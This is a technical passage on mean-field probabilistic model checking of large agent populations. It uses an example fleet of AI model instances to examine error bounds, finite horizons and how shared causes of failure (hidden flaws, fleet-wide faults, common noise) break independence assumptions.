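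A threshold near the critical value can also give a wrong verdict, even though the formula is then robust. With a threshold of 0.092, the small chain gives "false", because the calculated probability, 0.0925, is above the threshold. But fleets of up to roughly 1,400 instances have a probability below 0.092, so the right answer for them is "true". The closer the threshold is to the calculated probability, the larger the population has to be before the theorem applies. A cautious operator would therefore check the margin between the two as well as the verdict.

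Few thresholds produce an exact tie. For the simple fleet formula and a clean instance, only one threshold between 0 and 1 is bad. An inner formula adds a few more, such as the values at which its probability curve has a peak, a trough or a flat stretch. For a formula with k thresholds, the bad combinations form a set of measure zero in the k-dimensional cube of all possible choices, so the probability of picking one at random is zero. But people do not pick thresholds at random, and copying the calculated value can easily produce a bad one.

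The same ties can prevent the algorithm from finishing. A computer calculates a probability only to a certain precision, so it obtains an interval containing the true value. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the program repeats the calculation more precisely until the threshold falls outside. If the true value equals the threshold, the threshold always stays inside and the program never stops. Finding the switching times poses a similar problem. When a curve passes from one side of the threshold to the other, the program can locate the crossing to any precision, but it may be unable to decide whether a curve touches the threshold or just misses it.

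A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every input in a finite time. Checking CSL formulas on chains with constant, rational rates is decidable, because theorems about transcendental numbers let an algorithm determine whether a probability exactly equals its threshold. For rates that change with time, Bortolussi and Hillston conjecture that the problem is undecidable in general. They prove that it is quasi-decidable, which means that an algorithm solves it for all choices of thresholds except a set of measure zero, and still solves it after small enough changes to a choice that works. The exceptions depend only on the small chain, so a program that fails to finish is a sign of possible danger.

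Robustness in this sense concerns the thresholds, not the rates. An operator would have to estimate the rates a and b from data, and errors in those estimates can change the verdict. If the true value of b is 0.133 rather than 0.1, the probability of a fault within 24 hours is 15.2%, and the formula is false. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon and Katoen, 2026) deals with this kind of uncertainty. It examines whether a group of agents with limited memory and incomplete information has a strategy that still meets a specification when the transition probabilities are somewhat off, and how much computation it takes to find out.

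### Why the horizon has to be finite

The limit theorems cover only a fixed time T, and a small change to the fleet shows what can go wrong beyond it. Suppose a is 0, so that instances catch faults only from each other. Suppose also that 10% of them start faulty and that operators repair each faulty instance at a rate of 0.05 per hour. In the fluid equation, the faulty fraction rises to 50% and stays there. In a finite fleet, every instance will eventually be clean at the same time by chance, and no fault can arise after that. The long-run probability that an instance is faulty is therefore 0 in a fleet of any finite size, but 0.5 in the limit. A large fleet would take so long to become clean that a check over 24 hours would not detect the difference.

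Unbounded time creates a second problem for nested formulas. A probability that keeps oscillating, like a sine wave, could cross its threshold infinitely often, and no program can store an infinite list of crossings.

Long-run properties can still be checked for models whose fluid equation has a single equilibrium that attracts every solution, because the long-run behaviour of one agent then also converges to that of the small chain. Bortolussi and Hillston use this for the worm model, in which 86.4% of computers are patched at equilibrium. There, a patched computer has a probability of about 0.028 of being infected within the next 10 units of time, while a susceptible one has a probability of 0.85. The long-run probability that a computer is in a state where this risk is at most 0.1 is therefore 0.864.

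### Other checkers built on the same limit

Latella, Loreti and Massink (2013), in *On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking*, work in discrete time. At each tick of a clock, every agent either makes a transition or stays where it is, and a difference equation replaces the differential equation. Properties are written in PCTL, a logic much like CSL but with time measured in steps. Bortolussi and Hillston work out which states satisfy each part of a formula, from the innermost part outwards, whereas the prototype tool FlyFast starts from the one state in question and generates others only as needed.

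FlyFast would use a recursive function to find the probability that a clean instance turns faulty within k steps. The function returns 1 if the instance is faulty and 0 if it is clean with no steps left. Otherwise it advances the occupancy measure by one tick, calls itself for each possible next state with k − 1 steps, and adds up the results, weighted by the probability of each state. The state includes the occupancy measure at every call, so the time-dependence of nested formulas needs no separate treatment. With hourly ticks, the fleet's probability of a fault within 24 hours is 8.3% instead of 9.2%, because new faults cannot spread until the next tick. Shorter ticks would bring the two figures closer together.

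All the agents in this model may change state in the same tick, but each makes its own random draw once the occupancy measure is given. The draws therefore average out in a large population, even though the simultaneous changes appear to break the rule that each transition involves only a few agents. Latella and colleagues prove that their procedure is asymptotically correct. A fleet-wide jump would not average out in this way, because a single draw would determine what happens to many agents.

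The logic MF-CSL, by Kolesnichenko and colleagues, expresses properties of the population rather than of a single agent. As Bortolussi and Hillston describe it, its basic statements put a bound on the expected fraction of agents that satisfy a CSL property, such as "at least 90% of instances have a probability below 0.15 of turning faulty within 24 hours". In the example fleet, this statement is true at launch, when all instances satisfy the CSL property, and false after 5.5 hours, when none does. Latella and colleagues note that the work on MF-CSL relies on Bortolussi and Hillston's results.

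The faulty fraction can vary considerably around its expected value. In a fleet of 1,000, it averages 9.2% after a day, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. *Central Limit Model Checking* (2018) estimates the probability that the whole population enters a given region, such as "more than 15% faulty", by adding normally distributed fluctuations to the deterministic trajectory. It does not allow nested formulas, and it excludes unbounded time for the same reason as Bortolussi and Hillston.

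Two other extensions still check single agents but cover a wider range of properties. *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations* (2017) covers properties described by a timed automaton, a small machine with a clock that follows the agent's history and accepts or rejects it. Such an automaton can specify a sequence of events with deadlines between them. The method combines the agent and the automaton into one larger agent and computes the probability that the automaton accepts. It also corrects for finite populations, using equations for the variance and higher moments of the occupancy measure.

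*Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models* (2015) attaches numbers to states and transitions, so that a formula can refer to losses or gains. If each hour in the faulty state counts as a loss of one unit, the expected loss per instance over the first day is the integral of f from 0 to 24, about 0.73. An operator could use this to check whether an instance spends, on average, less than an hour of its first day in the faulty state.

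More recent work on related problems uses other methods. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes hybrid methods that model rare kinds of agent as random and numerous kinds as deterministic. These would suit a fleet in which a few instances coordinate thousands of workers, since the failure of one coordinator does not average out. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of applications, describes the field's shift from checking given systems towards using temporal logic to construct controllers that satisfy a specification by design.

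For LLM agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points to PCTL and to checkers in the style of PRISM, a widely used exact tool. For a population, such checkers run into state-space explosion. In Latella and colleagues' worm example, PRISM took 108 seconds to check one property with only eight computers. Checking an instance on its own avoids this problem but leaves out the influence of the others. In the example fleet, that would mean reporting a risk of 2.4% when the true figure is close to 9.2%.

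## How accurate the approximation is in simulated populations

The limit theorems show that the error of a mean-field check goes to zero as the population grows, but their bounds are too loose to give a useful estimate of the error for 15 or 150 agents. We can measure the error in simulations by counting how often one agent shows the behaviour being checked and comparing that frequency with the fluid result.

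### The client-server test

Bortolussi and Hillston did this for their client-server model. A client sends a request, waits for the reply, pauses and sends another request. A client that waits too long times out and must recover before sending another request. A server takes a request, processes it, replies and logs the exchange. Processing takes ten units of time on average, and a waiting client times out at a rate of 0.01 per unit. With twice as many clients as servers, many requests wait for a free server.

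They calculated two probabilities for a single client. One is the probability that it times out within a time T, and the other is the probability that it does so before any server has served it:

```
F≤T timeout
(request or wait) U≤T timeout
```

The text of their paper lists *request* and *wait* as the unsafe states of the second formula. This must be a misprint, because a client starts in *request*, so the probability would be zero for every T. The text of the 2015 journal version by Bortolussi and Hillston has the same error, but its graph labels give the formula as printed here, with *request* and *wait* as the safe states. The unsafe state is *think*, which a client enters once a server has replied.

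Bortolussi and Hillston simulated 10,000 runs for 10 clients with 5 servers (N = 15) and for 100 clients with 50 servers (N = 150). The simulated probabilities were very close to those from the fluid approximation in both cases. They present the comparison in graphs and give no figure for the gap. An estimate from 10,000 runs has a standard error of up to half a percentage point, so the test could not reliably detect a smaller gap. The agreement held when they started the clock up to 25 time units after launch, for other mixes from 10 clients with 8 servers to 20 clients with 2, and for populations ten times as large.

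The fluid calculation took about 200 milliseconds regardless of N. It was about 100 times faster than simulation for N = 15 and about 1,000 times faster for N = 150, so the simulations took roughly 20 seconds and 200 seconds. An exact check would have had to cover about 16,000 possible combinations of state counts in the smaller system and about 4.1 billion in the larger one.

These are good results for such small populations, but they come from one model with one set of rates. Bortolussi and Hillston want many more experiments to find out which models and formulas the approximation works well for.

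### An error of order 1/N

In a single run, the occupancy measure typically differs from the fluid solution by an amount of order 1/√N. Over many runs, the deviations above and below mostly cancel, and the average is off by only about 1/N. In the fleet where clean instances catch faults from faulty ones, for example, the cancellation is incomplete because extra faulty instances leave fewer clean ones to infect. An excess of faulty instances therefore speeds up the spread by less than an equal shortfall slows it down. The net effect is proportional to the variance, which is of order 1/N.

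Gast and Van Houdt (2018), in *A Refined Mean Field Approximation*, worked out the size of this error for populations that have settled down:

```
E[h(X_N)] = h(π) + V/N + terms smaller than 1/N
```

Here π is the equilibrium of the fluid equation and h is any smooth function of the occupancy measure, such as the average queue length. The constant V depends on the slope and curvature of the drift at π and on the size of the random fluctuations there. A computer can calculate V in under a second, even for a model with 1,000 variables. Adding V/N to the usual result gives the refined mean-field approximation.

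The improvement is large in systems with only ten members:

| Quantity (N = 10) | Simulation | Mean-field approximation | Refined approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon model: average number of users with a given coupon | 1.530 | 1.250 | 1.517 |
| Supermarket model: average queue length | 2.804 | 2.353 | 2.751 |
| Pull/push model: average queue length | 2.304 | 1.636 | 2.295 |

In the supermarket model, each new job joins the shorter of two queues picked at random. In the pull/push model, servers pass jobs among themselves. In these examples, the ordinary approximation is 16% to 29% too low, and the refined one is less than 2% too low.

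All three figures are long-run averages, so they are not direct evidence about time-bounded properties. *A Refined Mean Field Approximation of Synchronous Discrete-Time Population Models* (Gast, Latella and Massink, 2018) extends the correction to finite times for models in which all agents move at each time step. In a computer-worm model with ten machines, the ordinary approximation of the fraction of machines in a given state was sometimes off by more than five percentage points, while the refined approximation was always within one point.

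Allmeier and Gast (2021) prove in *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* that the mean-field approximation of the probability that a given agent is in a given state at time t has an error of order 1/N, or 1/N² with the correction, even if no two agents are alike. The result also covers a property such as "fails within 24 hours" if the modeller adds a marker to the agent's state that stays on after its first failure. The constants in the error depend on t, so a longer horizon may need a larger population for the same accuracy.

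For the fleet with spreading faults, the correction can be worked out by hand and is about −0.66/N. With 100 instances, it lowers the estimated probability of a fault within 24 hours from 9.2% to 8.6%. With ten instances, it lowers the estimate to 2.7%. The exact answer is about 6.1%, so the corrected estimate is slightly less accurate than the original fluid value. The correction assumes small fluctuations around a single path, but in a fleet of ten there is a 79% chance that no instance turns faulty all day, and if one does, others often follow.

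Even so, the correction is useful to an operator, because the correctness theorem guarantees only that a large enough population size N₀ exists. If the correction, V/N, is much smaller than the margin between the calculated probability and the threshold, the population is probably large enough. For 1,000 instances and a threshold of 15%, the correction is 0.07 points and the margin is 5.75 points.

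### Where the approximation is poor

Heavy load is a common cause of error. Gast and Van Houdt point out that mean-field models of load balancing are quite inaccurate when servers are busy nearly all the time, even in systems of moderate size. In some of their pull/push examples, the ordinary approximation gives half the true response time, while the refined one is within 1% of it.

A mean-field estimate of a nonlinear measure can be inaccurate even when the fractions used to calculate it are nearly right. Gast and colleagues simulated a wireless network of ten sensors and five gateways, in which a sensor with data to send has to wait for a free gateway. They calculated the average response time by dividing the number of waiting sensors by the rate at which new sensors become ready to send. The simulated response time was almost 50% higher than the mean-field estimate.

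The error comes from replacing the quantities in a ratio with their averages. If a denominator is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, its average is 2, and 1/2 is 0.5. But the average of 1/1 and 1/3 is about 0.67. In a small network, the number of sensors that could become ready is sometimes close to zero, which makes the ratio very large. Gast and colleagues got much closer to the simulation by correcting the ratio itself. Correcting each fraction before dividing helped far less. With 1,500 nodes, the problem disappeared.

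The approximation is harder to correct when a system has several stable equilibria. In another of their models, agents hold opinion A or B, and random teams of three adopt their majority's opinion until everyone agrees. If 60% start with A, and acting on either opinion takes equally long, the fluid solution ends with everyone at A. With 160 agents, this matched the simulations well. With 32, chance sometimes led the whole group to agree on B. The average over runs was then far from both the ordinary and the refined approximation, because a small correction to a path that leads to A can't represent a population that sometimes ends at B.

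This matters for a check of one agent as well as for the population. Once a group reaches consensus, you can tell everyone's opinion from one member's, so the agents are completely dependent even though each step involved only three of them. A large population avoids this dependence if it starts clearly on one side of the dividing line, which is 50% here. The closer it starts to the line, the larger it has to be.

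Long horizons cause errors when the equilibrium attracts nearby solutions too weakly. Gast and colleagues demonstrate this with agents that have two states, 0 and 1. An agent in state 1 always returns to 0 at the next tick, and an agent in state 0 moves to 1 with probability α times the fraction of agents in state 0. With α = 0.6, disturbances die out exponentially, and the refined approximation is accurate at all times. With α = 0.75, they die out more slowly than exponentially, and the refined approximation breaks down after about 7 ticks for ten agents and 12 ticks for thirty. At this value of α, the long-run error of the ordinary approximation shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many agents instead of ten times.

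The theorems also assume even mixing, and many populations don't mix evenly. Dionigi and Keliger study random networks in which each agent affects only its neighbours, d of them on average. According to Dionigi and Keliger (2025), in *The effects of initial conditions on the accuracy of mean-field approximations*, the typical error is of order 1/√N or 1/d, whichever is larger, if the agents start in fairly similar conditions. In the worst case it is of order 1/√d. (Their error is that of the random fraction, not of its average, which is why 1/√N appears even when d is large.)

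Suppose a fleet has a million instances (N) and each exchanges messages with about 100 others (d). Then 1/√N is 0.001, 1/d is 0.01 and 1/√d is 0.1. These are not predictions, because each is multiplied by an unknown constant, but they suggest that adding instances would do little for accuracy unless each instance also had more contacts. The worst case requires starting states that fit the network in an unfavourable way. In a simple infection model, giving agents with more contacts a higher chance of starting infected is not enough to produce it.

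*Mean-Field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogenous Interactions* (Sridhar and Kar, 2021) also shows in simulations that the starting states matter. On networks with uneven contacts, the simple equation could still be accurate when the starting states were assigned at random, but it was highly inaccurate for some structured patterns. A larger set of equations, which follows each agent separately and accounts for who its neighbours are, remained accurate in those cases. But the number of equations in that set grows with the population, so using it gives up the main advantage of a mean-field check, which is that the computation needed does not grow with the population.

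### Separate random draws

In all of these tests, the simulated population has the same rules and rates as the fluid equation. Agreement between the two therefore shows that the approximation works, but not whether the rules describe a real population.

One of those rules is that each transition has its own separate randomness. In the client-server model, a time-out involves one client, and a request or a reply involves one client and one server. Gast and colleagues assume that any two agents move independently given the occupancy measure. Allmeier and Gast let a limited number of agents jump together, but each such interaction is independent of the others. Sridhar and Kar give every agent its own random clock.

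These simulations include no shared causes of failure, such as a bug that makes clients time out across the whole population or an update that reaches half of it at once. More runs or more agents would not add any. To test a shared cause, a program would have to decide at random at the start of each run whether it is present, for example whether the common weights have a hidden flaw, and then change every agent's rates accordingly. The close agreement at N = 15 is therefore no evidence that the method works for copies of a model that may all have the same flaw.

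## What changes when agents share a cause of failure

Shared weights alone do not invalidate a mean-field check. In the fleet where clean instances catch faults from faulty ones, shared weights give every instance the same rates, a = 0.001 and b = 0.1 per hour. The limit theorems still apply if the operator knows these rates and each fault is a separate random event.

Instances also fail almost independently when the operator knows about a flaw in the release, even if the flaw makes most of them fail. Suppose the operator knows that the current release spreads faults three times as readily, with b = 0.3. The fluid equation then gives a faulty fraction of 82% after 24 hours.

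The theorems do require each instance to have separate randomness. Instances get it from their different tasks and from the random draws that pick each piece of output. If a company switched off the random draws and gave a thousand instances the same input, they would probably all do the same thing and so count as a single instance for the theorems.

Dependence between agents therefore comes from a factor that is both shared and uncertain. This factor may be fixed before launch, occur at a single moment, or vary throughout the day, and each case needs a different replacement for the deterministic limit.

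### A flaw that nobody has noticed

Suppose one release in ten has a flaw that testing missed. The value of b is 0.1 for a normal release and 0.3 for a flawed one. Nobody can tell them apart at launch. The theorems assume that an agent's rates depend only on the occupancy measure. Here the rates also depend on the release, so the assumption fails.

For each value of b taken by itself, everything works as before. The faulty fraction follows one curve to 9.2% in a normal release and another to 82% in a flawed one. The limit is now a mixture of two deterministic curves, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. A larger fleet keeps the population closer to whichever curve it is on, but does nothing to settle which curve that is. The single-agent probability, averaged over everything random including the flaw, is

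```
0.9 × 0.0925 + 0.1 × 0.820 ≈ 0.165
```

This is above 0.15, so `P<0.15 (F≤24 faulty)` is false.

A modeller could easily get the opposite verdict by averaging b first. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12, and putting 0.12 into the fluid equation gives a faulty fraction of 12.5%, which passes. This shortcut fails because the faulty fraction does not rise in proportion to b. It is 9.2% at b = 0.1, 38% at 0.2 and 82% at 0.3, so a flawed release adds much more to the average faulty fraction than its share of b suggests. The formula becomes false once the probability of a flaw exceeds about 7.9%, but the check with the averaged rate passes until about 16%.

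Averaging can also overestimate the risk. If b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the true single-agent probability is 68%, while the average value of 0.3 gives 82%. At such high values most of the fleet is already infected, so increasing b further infects few additional agents.

The 16.5% failure probability describes an instance of a release picked at random, or the beliefs of an operator who does not know which kind of release is running. No actual release has this failure probability. Someone who wants the threshold to hold for the release in use needs the probability that this release satisfies the formula, which is 90%.

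The same ambiguity affects nested formulas. A standard checker evaluates an inner formula separately for each configuration of the population, while Bortolussi and Hillston's main theorem averages over configurations. With a hidden flaw, the two methods give different results however large the fleet is. At launch, the statement "this clean instance has a risk below 0.15" is false in every release under averaging, but true in nine releases out of ten if the checker includes the flaw in the configuration.

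### Exchangeable agents as a mixture

The instances are still exchangeable despite the hidden flaw, because swapping two labels changes nothing. As *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) states it, Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that, when there are two possible outcomes, the exchangeable processes are exactly the mixtures of sequences whose members are independent and all follow the same law. Hewitt and Savage later extended the result to far more general outcomes, which can include an agent's whole history.

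So agents in an infinite exchangeable sequence can depend on each other only through a shared law, which is first picked at random and which they then follow independently. The bag with two coins and the fleet with two kinds of release both work this way.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. If two instances are exchangeable and exactly one must fail, their failures have a correlation of −1, which no mixture can produce. In a large finite population, the theorem holds approximately for any small group of agents.

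*Chaoticity for multi-class systems and exchangeability within classes* shows that, as the population grows, exchangeable agents converge to a mixture exactly when their occupancy measure converges to a random limit. *On Kac's Chaos And Related Problems* (2012) quantifies convergence to a mixture without assuming that the agents become independent.

Checking the whole fleet reveals a shared flaw much sooner than checking any single instance. After 12 hours, 2.3% of instances are faulty in a normal release and 10.7% in a flawed one, an unmistakable difference across 100,000 instances. Finding one particular instance still clean at that time only lowers the probability that the release is flawed from 10% to 9.2%.

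The mixture also gives a simple formula for the dependence between two agents. Let q be the probability that an agent fails once the shared cause is given. In the fleet, q is 0.0925 or 0.820. Two agents are independent given the cause, so both fail with conditional probability q². Averaging over the cause, and writing E for the average, gives

```
P(one given agent fails) = E[q]
P(two given agents fail) = E[q²]
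covariance               = E[q²] − (E[q])² = Var(q)
```

The covariance between two agents' failures equals the variance of the conditional failure probability q. It is zero if q is known and positive otherwise, however many agents there are. For the two coins, q is 0.9 or 0.1 and its variance is 0.16. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives the correlation of 0.64. For the fleet, the variance is 0.0476, and dividing by 0.165 × 0.835 gives a correlation of about 0.35.

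A correlation of 0.35 sounds moderate, but it has a large effect on the probability that several instances all fail:

| Number of given instances | All faulty within 24 hours | Same, if independent with 16.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 1.4% | about 1 in 66 million |

The fleet as a whole changes even more. In a normal release of 100,000 instances, the faulty fraction after a day has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With the hidden flaw, it is about 22 points, and it stays there even if the operator adds another million instances.

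### A fault that hits every instance at once

A faulty update, or an outage in a tool that every instance uses, can change the state of the whole fleet at once. Such a change violates the assumption that each transition involves a fixed number of agents, so its effect on the occupancy measure does not shrink as the fleet grows.

*Hybrid Behaviour of Markov Population Models* (Bortolussi, 2012) proves a limit theorem for populations of N agents with two kinds of event. Events of the first kind happen at a rate proportional to N, and each changes the fractions of agents in the different states by about 1/N. In the limit, a differential equation describes their combined effect. Events of the second kind happen at a rate that does not grow with N, and each changes the fractions by a fixed amount, so they stay random in the limit. The result is a piecewise deterministic Markov process, which follows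 a differential equation until a random moment, jumps, and then follows an equation again from its new position.

The proof handles the large jumps one at a time. Until the first jump, the population stays close to the solution of its differential equation, by Kurtz's theorem. The time of the jump and the state just after it converge to those of the limit process, and the same argument applies from that state until the next jump. This works as long as the limit process cannot make infinitely many jumps in a finite time. The convergence is weaker than in Kurtz's theorem. The probabilities of the possible paths converge, but a single run no longer approaches a path that anyone could calculate in advance.

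In one of Bortolussi's examples, a worm that has already spread through a network activates on all clients at once, and each client fails independently with probability 0.33. These independent outcomes average out in a large network, so almost exactly 33% of the clients fail at the same moment.

The fleet example can include an event of this kind. Suppose that, on top of the usual faults, a fleet-wide fault strikes at a rate of 0.002 per hour and makes every clean instance faulty. It strikes within 24 hours with probability 1 − e^(−0.048), or 4.7%. An instance stays clean only if no such event occurs and it also escapes the ordinary faults:

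```
P(clean after 24 hours) = e^(−0.002 × 24) × (1 − 0.0925) ≈ 0.865
```

The single-agent probability of a fault is therefore 13.5%, which satisfies the threshold of 0.15.

A modeller who looked at only one instance would see an extra fault rate of 0.002 per hour and might add it to a. This treats the extra faults as separate events, and the fluid equation with a = 0.003 gives 24.0%. The result is a false alarm, the opposite of the error caused by the hidden flaw. Separate faults would appear steadily from the first hour and infect other instances all day. The shared fault causes no extra faults on 95% of days, and when it does occur, it leaves no instance to infect.

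The size of the event matters. Suppose each event hits only a tenth of the clean instances but comes ten times as often, at 0.02 per hour. Each instance then faces the same extra rate of 0.002, and its probability of a fault within a day is about 20%, between the other two figures. With these smaller events, timing matters too. If the only event comes at launch, faults have all day to spread from it, and 58% of the fleet is faulty after 24 hours, compared with 18% if it comes at the very end.

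*Finite State Mean Field Games with Common Shocks* (2024) models agents that choose actions to maximise a reward. A shock can change the agents' states, their rewards, and the rules by which they move between states. An outage might likewise change what instances try to do as well as whether they work. The fleet example leaves out that possibility.

### Jumps at known times

A shared event creates correlation between instances only if its timing or effect is uncertain. If an operator restarts all instances at midnight every day, the restart creates no correlation, and a modeller can solve the fluid equation up to midnight, reset the fractions and continue solving from there.

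The state of the fleet can also trigger an event. Suppose a monitoring program rolls back the release as soon as 5% of instances are faulty. In the mean-field limit, the faulty fraction reaches 5% after about 18.2 hours, so the rollback happens at a predictable time even though it affects every instance. Bortolussi proves convergence for triggers like this if the limiting path crosses the threshold cleanly.

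Convergence can fail if the path only touches the threshold. In an artificial example from the same paper, a quantity rises to exactly 5 at time 1, falls, and crosses 5 at time 4. Small fluctuations determine whether a finite population sets off the trigger the first time. However large the population, the trigger goes off near time 1 in some runs and near time 4 in others. Since it affects all the agents at once, ordinary noise makes them dependent without any outside cause.

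### Conditions that switch back and forth

A shared condition can also change the agents' transition rates without changing their current states. For example, a company might switch between two system prompts, or a tool might alternate between working well and working badly. The limit is again piecewise deterministic, with one differential equation for each condition.

Hufton, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Intrinsic noise in systems with switching environments*, explain that a larger population cannot remove this randomness, because the usual approximations rely on a large number of individuals and there may be only two environments. They simulated a population, typically of about 150, whose birth rate switches between a low and a high value. When the switching was slow, the population's size was near one of two levels most of the time. At an intermediate speed, its size was spread almost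 evenly between those levels. When the switching was fast, its size stayed around a single level in the middle.

Whether averaged rates are acceptable depends on how long the shared condition lasts compared with the time faults take to spread. If the fleet's b is 0.3 for a tenth of the time and changes many times an hour, the faulty fraction barely changes before b changes again, and the averaged value of 0.12 gives the right answer, 12.5%. If b stays the same all day, the right answer is 16.5%.

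For finite populations, Hufton and colleagues add the ordinary noise of order 1/√N to the piecewise deterministic limit. The limit alone confines the population to the range between its two levels, but in simulations the population also strayed outside that range. The corrected calculation agreed well with the simulations.

Switching between conditions can have effects that neither condition has by itself. Prodhomme and Strickler (2021), in *Large population asymptotics for a multitype stochastic SIS epidemic model*, study an infection from which people recover without becoming immune. The infection and recovery rates depend on a randomly changing environment, such as the weather or a lockdown. They cite earlier examples with several groups of people where the infection would die out in each environment alone but persists when the environments alternate. Checking each system prompt separately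 could miss a problem that appears only when the prompts alternate.

They also show that a large population protects an infection less against dying out by chance when the environment switches. If the infection can sustain itself in a constant environment, the expected time until it dies out by chance grows exponentially with the population. If it persists overall but would die out under one of the environments alone, that time grows only as a power of the population. A run of bad environments can bring the number of infected people close to zero, and chance can then end the infection.

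### Noise that every agent feels

Some shared causes vary continuously. Server traffic, for example, may slow down or speed up every instance in a fleet from minute to minute. Mathematicians call this common noise and usually model it with Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed. The rates then depend on both this path and the occupancy measure, so the drift is no longer a fixed function.

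Conditional propagation of chaos replaces propagation of chaos. Given the path of the common noise, any fixed number of agents become independent as the population grows. The occupancy measure converges to the conditional law of one agent, meaning the probabilities of its states given that path. This law is random because it depends on the path, which is random.

Melchor Hernandez (2026) proves such a result in *Backward-Forward Interacting Systems with Probability-Valued Strategies and Common Noise* for agents that adjust their strategies while a common Brownian motion affects them all. Each agent also has its own characteristics, drawn separately, but Melchor Hernandez notes that these do not remove the shared uncertainty as the population grows. Similarly, giving every instance a different task would not remove the effect of the traffic they share.

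Agents in a finite population still interact, so they remain dependent even when the common noise is given. Melchor Hernandez shows that the resulting error, measured as an expected squared distance, is of order 1/N if there are finitely many types of agent. The result holds only over a sufficiently short time interval, whose length depends on the model. *Quantitative Relative Entropy Estimates for Interacting Particle Systems with Common Noise* (Nikolaev, 2024) allows interactions that change abruptly with the distance between particles, whereas earlier work mostly required Lipschitz ones. The method fixes the path of the common noise and then applies an existing result for systems without common noise.

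Suppose traffic multiplies all fault rates in the fleet by the same factor, which varies during the day. The fluid equation keeps its form but runs on a shared random clock, so a day may contain more or fewer than 24 effective hours. If the number of effective hours is roughly normal, with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 6, the single-agent probability rises from 9.2% to 10.6%. The correlation between two instances is only about 0.04, but on about one day in five, more than 15% of the fleet is faulty by the end of the day. Without the common noise, a fleet of 100,000 would practically never reach that level in a day.

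Finance has a well-developed model of agents that raise each other's risk of failure and also share a common risk. *Large Portfolio Asymptotics for Loss From Default* (Giesecke, Spiliopoulos and colleagues, 2011) models a large pool of loans to firms. When one firm defaults, the default rate of every other firm rises by an amount of order 1/N, and the effect then fades. A common risk factor, such as the state of the economy, also moves all the default rates together. As the pool grows, the fraction of firms in default converges to a process that is still random and depends on the common factor, so the lender cannot remove this risk by making more loans.

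In their numerical tests, the limit was more accurate for pools that were more sensitive to the common factor. The common factor makes the ordinary approximation inaccurate, but the new limit includes it and leaves out only the randomness specific to each firm, which matters less when the common factor is strong.

### Why 1/N is harmless and 1/√N is not

Giesecke's model contains simultaneous jumps, because one default affects all the other firms at once, and yet only the common factor leaves any randomness in the limit. The effect of many small separate events depends on their number and their size. If they are independent, the variance of their sum is roughly the number of events times the square of the size:

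| Events per hour | Effect of each event | Variance added per hour | What remains in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| about N | 1/N | 1/N | a differential equation |
| about N | 1/√N, zero on average | 1 | common Brownian noise |
| about 1 | a fixed amount | 1 | random jumps |

Suppose each failure in a fleet raises the failure rate of every other instance by a millionth. If there are 1,000 failures in an hour, give or take about 32, they add 0.001 to the rate, give or take 0.00003. In a fleet 100 times as large, where each failure has a hundredth of the effect, about 100,000 failures also add 0.001. The uncertainty is ten times smaller, so the jumps in the rate add up to a predictable drift.

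Andreis and colleagues prove the general result by inserting an intermediate system between the real one and its limit. In the intermediate system, a smooth drift replaces the small side effects that each jump has on the other agents. On average, an agent in the real system differs from its counterpart in the intermediate system by at most a constant times 1/√N. The intermediate system has no simultaneous jumps, so the standard proof of independence applies to it.

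The outcome is different if each instance's effect is of order 1/√N and goes up or down at random. Suppose each instance nudges a shared setting once an hour. In a fleet of 10,000, each nudge is 0.01 in size, and their sum has a standard deviation of 100 × 0.01 = 1. In a fleet of a million, each nudge is only 0.001, but the standard deviation of the sum is still 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a normal random variable as the fleet grows, and the same sum affects every instance. The nudges must have mean zero, because otherwise their sum would grow like √N.

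*White-noise driven conditional McKean-Vlasov limits for systems of particles* (Erny, Löcherbach and Loukianova, 2021) shows that the kind of noise also depends on who draws the random size of a nudge. If the agent that causes the nudge draws its size, all the others receive the same nudge and the result is common noise. If each receiver draws its own, the noise is private and the agents become independent as usual. If the size depends on both draws, there is noise of both kinds. For example, an instance that writes a random error into a memory that all the others read would create common noise. If the entry is correct but each reader misunderstands it in its own way, the noise is private.

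Two papers from 2026 measure how fast the common noise takes shape as the number of agents grows. In *Emergence of Common Noise*, Bally and Löcherbach (2026) first replace the sum of small nudges with a normal random variable, using precise versions of the central limit theorem. They then compare the agents with copies that are independent given the common noise. With N agents, the squared error is of order 1/N, so four times as many agents halve the error. An earlier method for networks of neurons gave an error of order N^(−1/10) in a related measure, so halving it would take about a thousand times as many agents.

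The second paper, *Conditional propagation of chaos for systems of particles with polynomial interactions* (Bally and Löcherbach, 2026), studies nudges that come from groups of agents. Each group contributes the product of its members' random signals, and the agents need not be exchangeable. Common noise appears here too, but it can emerge very slowly as the number of agents, N, grows. In one example, where the weight of a pair falls with the square root of the distance between its members, the bound on the squared error shrinks like 1/(log N)², so going from a thousand agents to a million reduces it only by a factor of four.

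In both papers, no outside cause acts on all the agents in the finite system. All the random draws are separate, and the common noise comes from how the agents pool them. A fleet could therefore develop a shared cause of failure through a common memory or queue even if every instance ran on different weights.

A real fleet has only one size, so nobody can observe whether its effects scale like 1/N or 1/√N. An operator can still estimate how much the combined effect of all instances on a shared resource varies from hour to hour. If that variation changes the fault rates noticeably, it belongs in the model as common noise, whatever causes it.

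### When correlation changes the answer for one agent

The three time-varying causes can be compared with and without the spread of faults between instances. The averaged-rate calculation uses the right average fault rate for one instance but ignores the fact that the cause is shared:

| Shared cause | True single-agent probability, b = 0.1 | With averaged rates, b = 0.1 | Either calculation, b = 0 |
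|---|---|---|---|
| Fault hitting all instances, 0.002 per hour | 13.5% | 24.0% | 6.9% |
| Fault hitting a tenth of them, 0.02 per hour | about 20% | 24.0% | 6.9% |
| Traffic that speeds up or slows down all faults | 10.6% | 9.2% | 2.4% |

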